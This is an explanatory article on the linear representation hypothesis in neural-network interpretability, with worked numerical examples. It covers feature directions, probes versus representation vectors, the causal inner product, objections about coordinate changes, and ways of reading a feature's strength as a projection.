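# Neural network features as directions in activation space

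## Activation vectors and the idea of a feature

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its output. The inside of a network consists almost entirely of long lists of numbers. Nobody can understand a list of four thousand numbers just by reading it, so researchers look for smaller units that mean something on their own, which they call features. For example, one feature could be that a text is a question, and another could be that a photograph contains a dog's snout. The most common account of how networks store features treats each list of numbers as a point in a space with many dimensions and each feature as a direction in that space. Researchers call this claim the linear representation hypothesis.

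### From an input to a vector

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, which alternate between linear and non-linear steps. A linear step multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights and adds them up, usually with a constant. A non-linear step then transforms the result, for instance by replacing every negative number with zero, which is called ReLU.

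Suppose the incoming vector is (2, 1). A neuron with weights (1, −3) and constant 0.5 computes 2 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. A second neuron, with weights (1, 1) and no constant, computes 2 + 1 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output of this two-neuron layer is the vector (0, 3).

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input position. A vector with d entries is a point in a d-dimensional space, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) and most of the literature call activation space. Each neuron supplies one entry, so each neuron corresponds to one coordinate axis. In a layer with two neurons, the vector (0, 3) is the point at 0 on the first neuron's axis and 3 on the second's.

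Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, carry one vector for each token position through their layers. Attention blocks, which bring in information from other positions, alternate with small feed-forward networks called MLPs. Each block or MLP computes an update from the vector and adds it back. For example, a vector that starts at (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 3) after an attention block adds (0, 2) and an MLP adds (−0.5, 1). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and much of the work on feature directions takes its activation vectors from there.

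*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture singles out. The axes inside an MLP qualify because ReLU acts on each entry separately. The coordinates of the residual stream do not, because no such step acts on them. The paper explains why this matters with a thought experiment about word vectors, and lists the residual stream as another case. If a random invertible linear transformation is applied to all the vectors and its inverse is built into the weights that follow, the model behaves exactly as before, even though every coordinate now holds a different number. An individual coordinate of the residual stream therefore has no special claim to meaning, and researchers have to choose which directions to study in some other way.

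### Lengths, angles and flat boundaries

The activations of two neurons can be drawn as an arrow on a plane, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. The activation vector a = (3, 4) is the arrow from the origin to the point (3, 4), and by Pythagoras its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length, and is usually written as a unit vector, which is an arrow of length 1. For example, u = (0.8, 0.6) is a unit vector because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

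To compare two vectors, multiply their matching entries and add the results. This is the dot product:

u · a = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.8

The dot product is positive when the arrows point roughly the same way, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. It equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine. Here that is 4.8 / (1 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. Stretching a to (6, 8) doubles the dot product to 9.6 but leaves the cosine at 0.96, because the cosine measures only agreement in direction, while the dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths.

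In the linear step described earlier, each neuron takes the dot product of its weights with the incoming vector and adds its constant. Any information a layer uses from the vector below first passes through these dot products, which is partly why directions are a natural place to look for features.

In two dimensions, the points x for which u · x = 2 form a straight line at right angles to the direction u. The point (3, 4), with a dot product of 4.8, lies on one side of the line, and the point (1, 1), with 1.4, lies on the other. In three dimensions the points form a plane, and in d dimensions they form a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions, called a hyperplane. The hyperplane divides the space in two. Activation vectors with a dot product above 2 lie on one side, and those with a dot product below 2 lie on the other.

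### Three things called a feature

People use "feature" to mean a property of the input, whatever inside the network tracks that property, or the phrase describing either.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a property of text, expressed as a function that gives every text a number. Examples include whether the text is a question, whether its sentiment is positive, whether it is about dogs, and whether a number should come next. The value depends only on the text, so a feature exists even if no model has ever tracked it. Whether a particular model tracks it at a particular layer has to be tested by experiment.

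A single neuron or a direction might track a property, and the match can be imperfect. Suppose the activation vector's dot product with some direction is high on French text and also on English text about Quebec. A high dot product then doesn't guarantee that the text is written in French, though a researcher who calls the direction "the French feature" may not notice.

Verbal labels of this kind can also cover two different properties. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give gender as an example. One group of researchers asked whether masculine nouns such as "king" could be turned into feminine counterparts such as "queen". Another studied gender bias in sentences about people such as nurses. Both properties can reasonably be called "gender", but finding a direction for one is not evidence of a direction for the other.

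The property itself is hard to define, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", although it looks like a mixture of two. The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network may have discovered first. Their example is a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, might use before any chemist recognises it. The third, which they had in mind while writing, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They concede that this is slightly circular and say they are not overly attached to it. It also defines the property in terms of the thing that tracks it, whereas Garg and colleagues carefully separate the two. Garg and colleagues' definition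 of the property as a function of the text is a cleaner starting point, but it doesn't specify which of the endlessly many functions are worth looking for.

### From neurons to directions

In the simplest case, each neuron would track one property. Elhage and colleagues describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for red, another only for a left-facing curve, and another only for a dog's snout. Some real neurons come close, including many in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, that detect curves and similar simple shapes. But the same researchers found that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

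A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that fire on unrelated clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". It is hard to tell what the network has detected just from the fact that such a neuron is active.

A single neuron can respond to unrelated things even when the network keeps its features perfectly distinct. Suppose a picture of a cat produces the activation vector (0.8, 0.6) in two neurons, and a picture of a car produces (0.6, −0.8). These activations are measured before any non-linear step, so they can be negative. The first neuron is active at 0.8 for the cat and 0.6 for the car, so a researcher who examines only that neuron sees a mixture of the two. But the dot product with the direction (0.8, 0.6) is 1 for the cat and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 for the car, so measuring along that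 direction detects the cat without responding to the car.

A typical layer also seems to have too few neurons to give each concept its own. *Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thousands of dimensions in such a layer with the millions of distinct concepts that a network seems to represent. If a layer does hold more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. Superposition is therefore one explanation of polysemantic neurons, but not the only possible one. In the cat and car example, the layer had as many neurons as features, and both neurons still responded to both features.

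Directions include neurons as a special case, because each neuron is itself a direction. The first axis of the graph paper, for example, is the direction (1, 0). But a layer has a finite number of neurons and an unlimited number of directions, so researchers have to say which directions matter and give evidence for their choice.

### Word vectors and the origin of the hypothesis

The first popular evidence for meaningful directions came from word embeddings, which assign each word a single vector learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that simple arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result whose closest word vector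 is that of "Queen". If this works for many pairs, then the difference between the vectors for "Man" and "Woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "King" and "Queen", and that shared difference is a candidate for a gender direction.

"Closest" here usually means "with the highest cosine", and the search excludes the three words in the question. This exclusion can change the answer. Suppose king is (6, 2), man is (2, 2), woman is (2, 3) and queen is (5, 4), all invented numbers. Then king − man + woman is (6, 3), which has a cosine of about 0.98 with queen and 0.99 with king. Queen is the answer only because king is excluded. A correct answer therefore shows that the result is close to the right word, but not that the two arrows are equal.

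A larger test soon made the result look narrower. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set, or BATS. Gladkova and colleagues trained their own word vectors with the method from *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014). These vectors scored 80.4% on the older Google analogy test but only 28.5% on BATS. Lee and colleagues describe a similar gap, between the 75% accuracy reported for GloVe on analogy questions and a score of under 30% on BATS, but those two figures come from different sets of vectors.

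The difference comes from the questions. The Google test covers a small set of relations, and more than half of its semantic questions ask about countries and their capitals. BATS has 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. Gladkova and colleagues give the full breakdown for a second type of vector, computed from counts of which words occur together, and accuracy varies widely between relations. With one typical setting, it was 77% for capitals, 71% for regular plurals, and zero for animals and their shelters. It was only 25% for male and female pairs such as actor and actress, the relation that made word arithmetic famous.

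Gladkova and colleagues note that a low score could mean either that the vectors encode the relation poorly or that they encode it in a form that adding and subtracting cannot recover. Later work supports the second explanation for at least some relations. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) does not require the arrows to be parallel. It tests only whether a hyperplane can separate the two groups of words, and finds regularities under this weaker condition. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) separate two patterns that the standard test does not distinguish. The first is that arrows from countries to cities may be similar merely because countries sit in one region of the space and cities in another, in which case France to London fits about as well as France to Paris. The second, a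 regular link between correctly matched pairs, is a stronger finding. They judge the standard test flawed but still conclude that several popular embeddings encode linguistic regularities.

Word embeddings give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, but the activation vectors inside a deep network change with the context, so results about word embeddings do not automatically apply to activations. Garg and colleagues trace the link between the two to 2016 work by Alain and Bengio, who found that simple linear classifiers could extract properties such as the presence of a cat from the activations of vision models, and that they worked increasingly well in deeper layers.

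The current form of the hypothesis dates from 2022, when Elhage and colleagues wrote that they often think of networks as having "features of the input" represented as "directions in activation space". They added that this was not a trivial claim, and they left open whether it holds for all features or only some, which was later disputed. Their experiments used small networks trained on synthetic data, and they said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

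Cognitive scientists used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 1976 for the idea that people encode numbers along an imaginary line. Lee and colleagues searched Google Scholar for the phrase in December 2025 and counted 2 new papers in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The counts show how fast the phrase spread, but not how well the claim has held up. In a substantial share of the papers that the survey classifies, researchers use the hypothesis to justify choosing linear tools but do not test it.

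## What it means for a feature to be a direction

The claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space contains at least two claims. The first is that when a feature is present, the network adds a particular vector to the activation vector. The second is that a researcher or a later layer can recover the feature's value by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a particular vector. The added vector and the one used to recover the value need not be the same, and either claim can hold without the other.

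### Putting a feature in and reading it out

Garg and colleagues give the two claims separate names. Suppose a text has feature values z₁, z₂ and so on up to z_m. Under linear representation, every feature has a representation vector aᵢ, and the activation f is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value:

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

With the vectors as the columns of a matrix A, this becomes f = Az. Under linear accessibility, every feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that the dot product bᵢ · f is within a small error ε of zᵢ for every text in a chosen set.

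For example, the features "about cats" and "happy in tone" might have the representation vectors a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8). A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 then has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). The dot product of this activation with a_cat is 2.6 instead of 2, because a_happy points partly in the direction of a_cat. The probe vector b_cat = (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with a_cat and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with a_happy, so its dot product with the activation is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, the correct cat value. Similarly, the dot product of b_happy = (0, 1.25) with the activation is 1, the correct happy value. The best probe vector for a feature therefore depends on which other features the layer represents.

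Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Suppose a layer has three features with representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one of them is present at a time, with a value of 1. Each possible activation is different, so a lookup table could recover every value. But a probe vector for the third feature would need a dot product near 1 with (1, 1) and near 0 with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is impossible because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two vectors, so its dot product with the probe vector is the sum of theirs, which would also be near 0. The best probe vector is (1/3, 1/3), which is off by 1/3 whichever feature is present.

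A linear readout can recover a feature even when the layer doesn't represent it as a multiple of a fixed vector. Suppose a layer stores a single feature z as the vector (z, z²). The first coordinate gives the value of z exactly. But raising z from 1 to 2 moves the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 4), whereas multiplying a fixed vector by z would have doubled the activation to (2, 2).

The difference matters because interpretability methods rely on different claims. Steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations during a run to see how the output changes, relies on linear representation. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers or regressors trained on activations to predict a feature, rely on linear accessibility, as does a neuron in the next layer that needs the feature's value in a single step. Elhage and colleagues treated accessibility as a consequence of representation, but Garg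 and colleagues prove that accessibility is the stronger requirement and that it reduces the number of features a layer can hold.

### How far apart the two vectors can be

In the cat example, b_cat and a_cat are about 37 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues prove in their Proposition 9 that this angle can be close to 90 degrees for every feature in a layer and the probes can still recover all the values accurately, as long as each text contains only a few features. In their construction, the features' representation vectors point in nearly the same direction as each other, and so do their probe vectors.

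The construction starts by giving each feature a private direction of its own. It then adds one large shared vector to all the representation vectors and a different large shared vector to all the probe vectors. With two features in four dimensions, the result could be:

- a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3)
- a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

In a dot product between a representation vector and a probe vector, each three is multiplied by zero, so b₁ · a₁ = 1 and b₁ · a₂ = 0, and the readings are perfect. But all four vectors have length √10, so the cosine between a₁ and b₁ is only 1/10, an angle of about 84 degrees. The cosine between a₁ and a₂ is 9/10, an angle of about 26 degrees. A researcher who compared only a₁ and a₂ might conclude that the network barely distinguishes the two features, even though it keeps them completely separate. Accurate reading requires each feature's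 representation vector to be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probe vectors, but the representation vectors don't have to be orthogonal to one another.

This arrangement needs long vectors. When b · a = 1, the cosine between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so a small cosine requires a large product. By Proposition 11, if no vector is longer than γ and no reading is off by more than ε, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 0.95, which means an angle of at most about 18 degrees. With γ = √10 and no error, it falls to 0.1, the value in the example above. The proposition's guarantee for two different features is looser. With lengths of at most 1 and an error of 0.05, the cosine between their representation vectors stays below about 0.4, and this upper bound shrinks to zero as the error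 does. Each feature has what is effectively a single direction, at right angles to all the others, only when the lengths are close to 1 and the error is very small.

These results show what is possible but do not establish how trained models arrange their features. They do help settle a practical question about sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. A sparse autoencoder uses one set of weights to detect each entry (the encoder) and another to rebuild the activation (the decoder). The two sets often differ, and Garg and colleagues report some confusion over which holds the "true" feature vectors. On their account, the encoder weights serve as probe vectors and the decoder weights as representation vectors, so there is no reason to expect one true set.

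### Three versions and the causal inner product

Researchers had meant different things by calling a feature a direction before Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three versions of the idea in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace version, the differences between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", all lie along one line. In the measurement version, a linear probe can give the probability that a concept has a certain value, such as the probability that the output will be in French. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes one concept, such as the output language, without changing others.

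Park and colleagues connect the three at the last step of a language model. The model has by then turned the context into a vector λ, and it has an unembedding vector γ for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product λ · γ, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens and taking the logarithm gives

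log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ_queen − γ_king)

Suppose λ is (1, 2) and the unembedding vector for "queen" minus the one for "king" is (0, 1). The dot product is 2, so "queen" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as "king". If the difference between "woman" and "man" is (0, 0.5), the dot product is 1 and "woman" is about 2.7 times as likely as "man". Both differences point the same way, so one direction can be used to measure gender for both pairs, which is how the subspace version leads to the measurement version. If French text were disproportionately about men, a trained probe for French could pick up that correlation, but a direction built from word pairs would not.

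To intervene on a concept, Park and colleagues need a vector that, when added to λ, raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing, for example, the probability of French relative to English. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word cannot be in French and Russian at once. The added vector must have a positive dot product with the direction used to read its own concept, and a dot product of zero with the directions used to read all concepts causally separable from it. Garg and colleagues place a requirement of the same form on representation and probe vectors.

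The vector that changes a concept generally differs from the vector that reads it, but a suitable inner product converts one into the other. An inner product combines two vectors into a number, as the dot product does, but it can weight the axes differently or mix them. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product as one under which the reading vectors of causally separable concepts are at right angles. They prove that, given enough such concepts, multiplying any concept's reading vector by this inner product's matrix gives the vector that changes the concept.

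Suppose gender has the reading vector (2, 1) and language has (2, −1). Their ordinary dot product is 4 − 1 = 3, and their cosine is 0.6. If the inner product instead weights the first axis by 1/4 and the second by 1, it becomes (1/4) × 4 − 1 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal under this inner product. Applying the same weights to the gender vector gives (0.5, 1). The ordinary dot product of (0.5, 1) with the gender reading vector is 2, and with the language reading vector is 1 − 1 = 0, so adding (0.5, 1) to λ changes gender but not language.

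To find the weights in a real model, Park and colleagues assume that little can be inferred about a random vocabulary word's value on one concept from its value on a causally separable one. For example, learning that a random word is French barely helps in predicting whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption rules out most inner products but still leaves one free number per dimension. They have no principle for setting these numbers, so they make the simplest choice and weight by the inverse of the unembedding vectors' covariance matrix (the table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together). Axes along which the unembedding vectors vary more then count for less.

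Park and colleagues tested the result on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, a language model from 2023. For 26 of 27 concepts, word pairs lined up with the average direction of the concept's other pairs much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French-to-Spanish direction also separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, although they had built it only from word pairs. The gender direction did not separate these passages. In one intervention, they used the text "Long live the", for which the most likely next word was "king". Adding a small multiple of the gender vector made "Queen" the most likely, and adding three times as much pushed "king" out of the top five.

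### Objections to the last-layer theory

The proofs depend on the formula that turns the final vector into word probabilities, and earlier layers do not feed directly into that formula. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address intermediate layers. Lee and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, because in experiments linear structure tends to be clearest in the middle of a network. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as refusal and truthfulness worked best at the 15th layer. The proofs therefore do not justify most of the probing and steering that people do in practice.

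Lee and colleagues suggest that simple algebra can connect the three versions at any layer. If the same vector v is used both to read a feature and to change it, adding αv to an activation raises the reading by α times the squared length of v. With v = (1, 1) and α = 0.5, the reading goes up by 1. The algebra is correct, but it holds for any vector, even a random one, and it covers only the reading. Whether the model's output changes to match can be determined from the last-layer theory, but only for the last layer.

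The theory also requires concepts that have word pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that truthfulness has no such pair. No single word swap turns true answers into false ones.

Another objection concerns the evidence for the causal inner product. Park and colleagues found that most of their 27 concept directions were nearly orthogonal under it, as the theory predicts for causally separable concepts. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their cosine is typically around 1/√d in d dimensions, or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where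 it should not. Lee and colleagues note that weighting by the inverse covariance can also make random vectors more nearly orthogonal. Near-orthogonality is therefore weak evidence that two concepts are causally separable.

The exceptions may be more informative. In the original experiment, the direction from lower-case to capitalised words overlapped with most of the language directions but not with French-to-Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises every noun. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three newer models. They concede that high dimension and reweighting can produce near-orthogonality, so they examine which pairs depart from it. The departures follow known relationships between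 languages. This is better evidence that the directions carry linguistic information, because chance alone would not produce that pattern, but it doesn't show that the inverse covariance is the right choice of weights. Adding the vectors shifted the probabilities of individual words but had limited effect on the text the models generated.

### What happens when the coordinates change

The causal inner product was necessary because the vector that changes a concept and the vector that reads it are different kinds of object. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that this difference exists at every layer, and that researchers often miss it because a computer stores both vectors as lists of d numbers. The paper calls a vector added to an activation a displacement. A vector used to read a value can be called a readout.

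A displacement and a readout change differently when the coordinates change, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment about word vectors. Suppose a researcher multiplies the first entry of every activation by ten and adjusts the later weights to compensate. The displacement v = (1, 1) is a difference between activations, so it becomes (10, 1). The readout w = (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same values as before. For example, the old readout gave 3 + 4 = 7 for the activation (3, 4), and the new one gives 0.1 × 30 + 4 = 7 for the rescaled activation (30, 4).

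The dot product of the displacement v and the readout w was 1 + 1 = 2, and it is still 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Adding v still raises the reading by 2, so nothing about the model has changed. But the cosine between v and w has fallen from 1, when they were the same list of numbers, to 2 / (√101 × √1.01) ≈ 0.20, an angle of about 79 degrees. In general, changing coordinates with an invertible matrix A turns a displacement v into Av and a readout w into (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

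A cosine between a probe vector and a steering vector is therefore meaningful only relative to a choice of coordinates or inner product. Whether a feature's two vectors coincide, as in Proposition 11, also depends on that choice, because the stretch makes them differ without changing what the network computes. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting readouts into displacements works under every invertible change of coordinates, except the one that sends every readout to zero. An inner product supplies a rule, but if the inner product stays fixed while the coordinates change, the rule works only under changes that preserve lengths, such as rotations. Uniform scaling is also harmless if the researcher cares only about direction.

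Park and colleagues' inner product avoids the problem in part because it changes with the data. In the earlier example, the reading vectors for gender and language were (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the weight of 1/4 on the first axis would correspond to a variance of 4. Stretching that axis tenfold gives (20, 1) and (20, −1) and raises the variance to 400, so the weight falls to 1/400. The causal inner product is still 400/400 − 1 = 0, but the ordinary cosine rises from 0.6 to about 0.995.

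Some changes of coordinates can be made in a real model without changing what it computes. An attention block sets how much one token draws on another by taking the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Stretching all the queries along one axis and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor leaves every dot product unchanged, so both versions fit the training data equally well. But the rescaling can change the cosines between keys. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by using these cosines to choose which stored keys to discard. It could therefore discard the keys of different tokens in two models that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues do not dispute that the method works well, but they object to explaining its success by angles that the model's function does not determine.

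One reply is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles in that model are facts about it, even if other weights would have worked equally well. Yao and colleagues accept this, but respond that anyone who draws a wider conclusion from such an angle should show that it is stable across training runs. That seems fair. An engineer monitoring one deployed model can rely on its coordinates, but a researcher needs evidence from more than one training run to claim that language models in general keep two concepts at right angles.

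### Lines, signed directions and vectors with a length

"Direction" is ambiguous in another way, because researchers use the word for three objects that differ in how many vectors count as the same direction.

| Object | What counts as the same as (3, 4) | An operation that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Any non-zero multiple, including (−3, −4) | Removing an activation's component along it |
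| Signed direction | Any positive multiple, such as (6, 8) | Telling "more French" from "more English" |
| Vector with a length | Only (3, 4) itself | Adding it to an activation |

Park and colleagues' subspace version uses signed directions, despite its name, so the difference from "queen" to "king" counts as the opposite of the difference from "man" to "woman". It does not fix a length, because the size of the difference may vary among a concept's word pairs.

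A concept without a natural opposite may need a length as well as a direction. "Animal", for example, has no counterpart in the way that "male" has "female", so there is no pair of words whose difference would give the direction. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to features such as whether the output is about an animal, and represents them as vectors.

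Yao and colleagues show how one study can switch between these objects. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues computed a difference in means, which is the average activation on inputs with a property minus the average on inputs without it. In one experiment they added this vector to activations at its original length, and in another they removed each activation's component along it. Suppose the vector is (2, 0) and the activation is (3, 4). Adding the vector gives (5, 4), and adding one five times as long gives (13, 4). Removing the component gives (0, 4), and would still do so if the vector were longer or reversed. Both interventions affected refusal, and Yao and colleagues consider both legitimate. But the removal experiment is evidence about a line, while the addition experiment also depends on the vector's sign and length, so the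 success of both does not by itself show that a single object explains the two results.

Differences in vector length also make steering results hard to compare. According to Yao and colleagues, Contrastive Activation Addition scales its steering vectors to a common length across behaviours but not across layers, although activations grow longer in later layers. A related method, Activation Addition, doesn't rescale its vectors, so their lengths depend on the sampled activations. A steering strength of 2 therefore doesn't represent the same size of change in the two methods.

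### All features or some

The hypothesis doesn't specify how many features it covers. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a strong version, in which networks represent all the features they use as linear directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some of them that way. Smith considered the weak version well supported and the strong version much more speculative, because finding many linear features is not strong evidence that there are no nonlinear ones.

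A single feature that a network uses but stores in another form would refute the strong version, and researchers have since reported several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Smith remarked in the discussion under his essay that supporters could still rescue the strong version by loosening the definition of "feature". He later wrote that he should have been more confident and should have called the essay "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

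The strong version also doesn't guarantee that people can understand the features. Smith gives the example of a counter that tracks how many times a network has repeated some internal step. The network could store the counter along a direction, as the strong version predicts, but that direction would not match anything in the input or output that a person could easily name. A large catalogue of understandable directions would therefore completely describe a network only if every feature had a direction and every direction had a meaning that people could understand.

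The weak version has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues observe that counterexamples cannot refute it, because anyone can reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some". Smith himself conceded that the evidence he had in mind showed little more than that at least one thing is represented linearly. Read literally, the weak version has been true since the first confirmed example. It also gives no reason to expect that the next feature someone studies will have a direction, and a finding in one model may not carry over to its successor. Yet Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version.

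### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with many specific ones. For each one, a researcher must specify the model, the layer or other location, the feature, and the inputs to test it on. The definition of the feature includes a way of scoring errors and the largest average error the researcher will tolerate. The researcher must also say whether the claim is about how the representation is formed or how it is used.

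A claim about formation holds if some linear readout of the activation h(x), with weights W and a constant b, predicts the feature's value y(x) well enough on average:

average error of W h(x) + b as a prediction of y(x) ≤ ε

Whether a feature counts as a direction can depend heavily on how the researcher defines it. Lee and colleagues cite *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), a study of a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at classifying a piece as black or white, but 99% accurate at the fourth layer at classifying it as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Both features describe the same board, but only the second counts as a direction if the error tolerance is 5%.

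The claim that a network uses a feature is stronger than the claim that a probe can extract it. The researcher must specify a change to the activation that should alter the feature, such as adding a vector, and the model's output must change accordingly. In the Othello network, changing a square from "mine" to "yours" should change which moves the network treats as legal. A successful probe cannot establish this, because later layers may not use the information it extracts.

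The proposal makes individual claims testable, but it does not cover everything people have meant by the hypothesis. Formation resembles linear accessibility, except that Garg and colleagues limit the error on every text in the chosen set, while Lee and colleagues limit the average error. A probe that fails badly on one text in a thousand could therefore meet Lee and colleagues' limit but not Garg and colleagues'. Neither formation nor use requires the activation to be a sum of representation vectors. The feature stored as (z, z²) would pass the formation test with no error, even though no fixed vector multiplied by z produces its activations.

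## Reading a feature's strength as a projection

Garg and colleagues' accessibility condition and Lee and colleagues' formation test both compare a feature's true value with the output of a linear readout. Researchers usually compute this output by projecting the activation vector onto a chosen direction. Different ways of doing this can give 1.3, 1.6, 2, 2.6 or 5.2 for the same feature in the same activation.

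### The formula and its variants

For an activation f and a chosen vector v, the scalar projection is

(f · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. To picture it, draw a line through the origin in the direction of v and drop a perpendicular onto it from the tip of f. The scalar projection is the distance from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular, with a minus sign if the foot lies on the opposite side from v.

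This section reuses the cat and happy features from the previous section. Their representation vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), their true values are 2 and 1, and the activation is (2.6, 0.8). Both representation vectors have length 1, so the scalar projection of the activation onto each is just the dot product, which is 2.6 for cat and 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2 for happy. Both results are higher than the true values, and the next subsection explains why.

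Directions that researchers estimate from data rarely have length 1. Suppose the estimate for cat came out as (2, 0). It points the right way but is twice as long, and this matters for some readings and not for others:

| Reading | Formula | v = (1, 0) | v = (2, 0) | v = (1, 0), activation doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | f · v | 2.6 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Scalar projection | f · v / ‖v‖ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
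| Coefficient | f · v / ‖v‖² | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Cosine | f · v / (‖f‖ ‖v‖) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A coefficient of 1.3 means that the part of the activation along v is 1.3 times as long as v. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used such coefficients to score six traits of a chatbot, including empathy and toxicity. Each trait vector was the difference between the average activation on responses with the trait and the average on responses with its opposite, so a score difference of 1 equals the gap between those averages. They chose this scaling to make scores more comparable between traits whose vectors differ in length.

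The cosine doesn't depend on the activation's length, so it is the same for a text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 as for one with values of 4 and 2. It also falls when an unrelated feature gets stronger. Suppose the layer has a third dimension, which it uses only for French, and the text has a French value of 3. The activation is now (2.6, 0.8, 3). Its dot product with the cat direction is still 2.6, but the cosine drops from 0.96 to 0.64, even though the text is as much about cats as before.

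Scaling a vector to length 1 can also give the wrong value. The dot product with the probe vector for cat, (1, −0.75), is exactly 2, the true value. But the probe vector has length 1.25, so the scalar projection onto it is only 1.6. A probe vector's length converts the reading into the feature's own units, and dividing by that length undoes the conversion. The order of the texts stays the same, so the scaling does no harm if the researcher needs only the order.

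### Subtracting a mean and adding a bias

Many researchers subtract an average activation μ before they project. This lowers every reading by the same amount, μ · v, because (f − μ) · v = f · v − μ · v. Suppose the average text in some collection has a cat value of 0.5 and a happy value of 0.5, so that μ = (0.8, 0.4). The cat probe gives 0.5 for μ, so the example text's reading falls from 2 to 1.5. The reading now measures how much more the text is about cats than the average text is.

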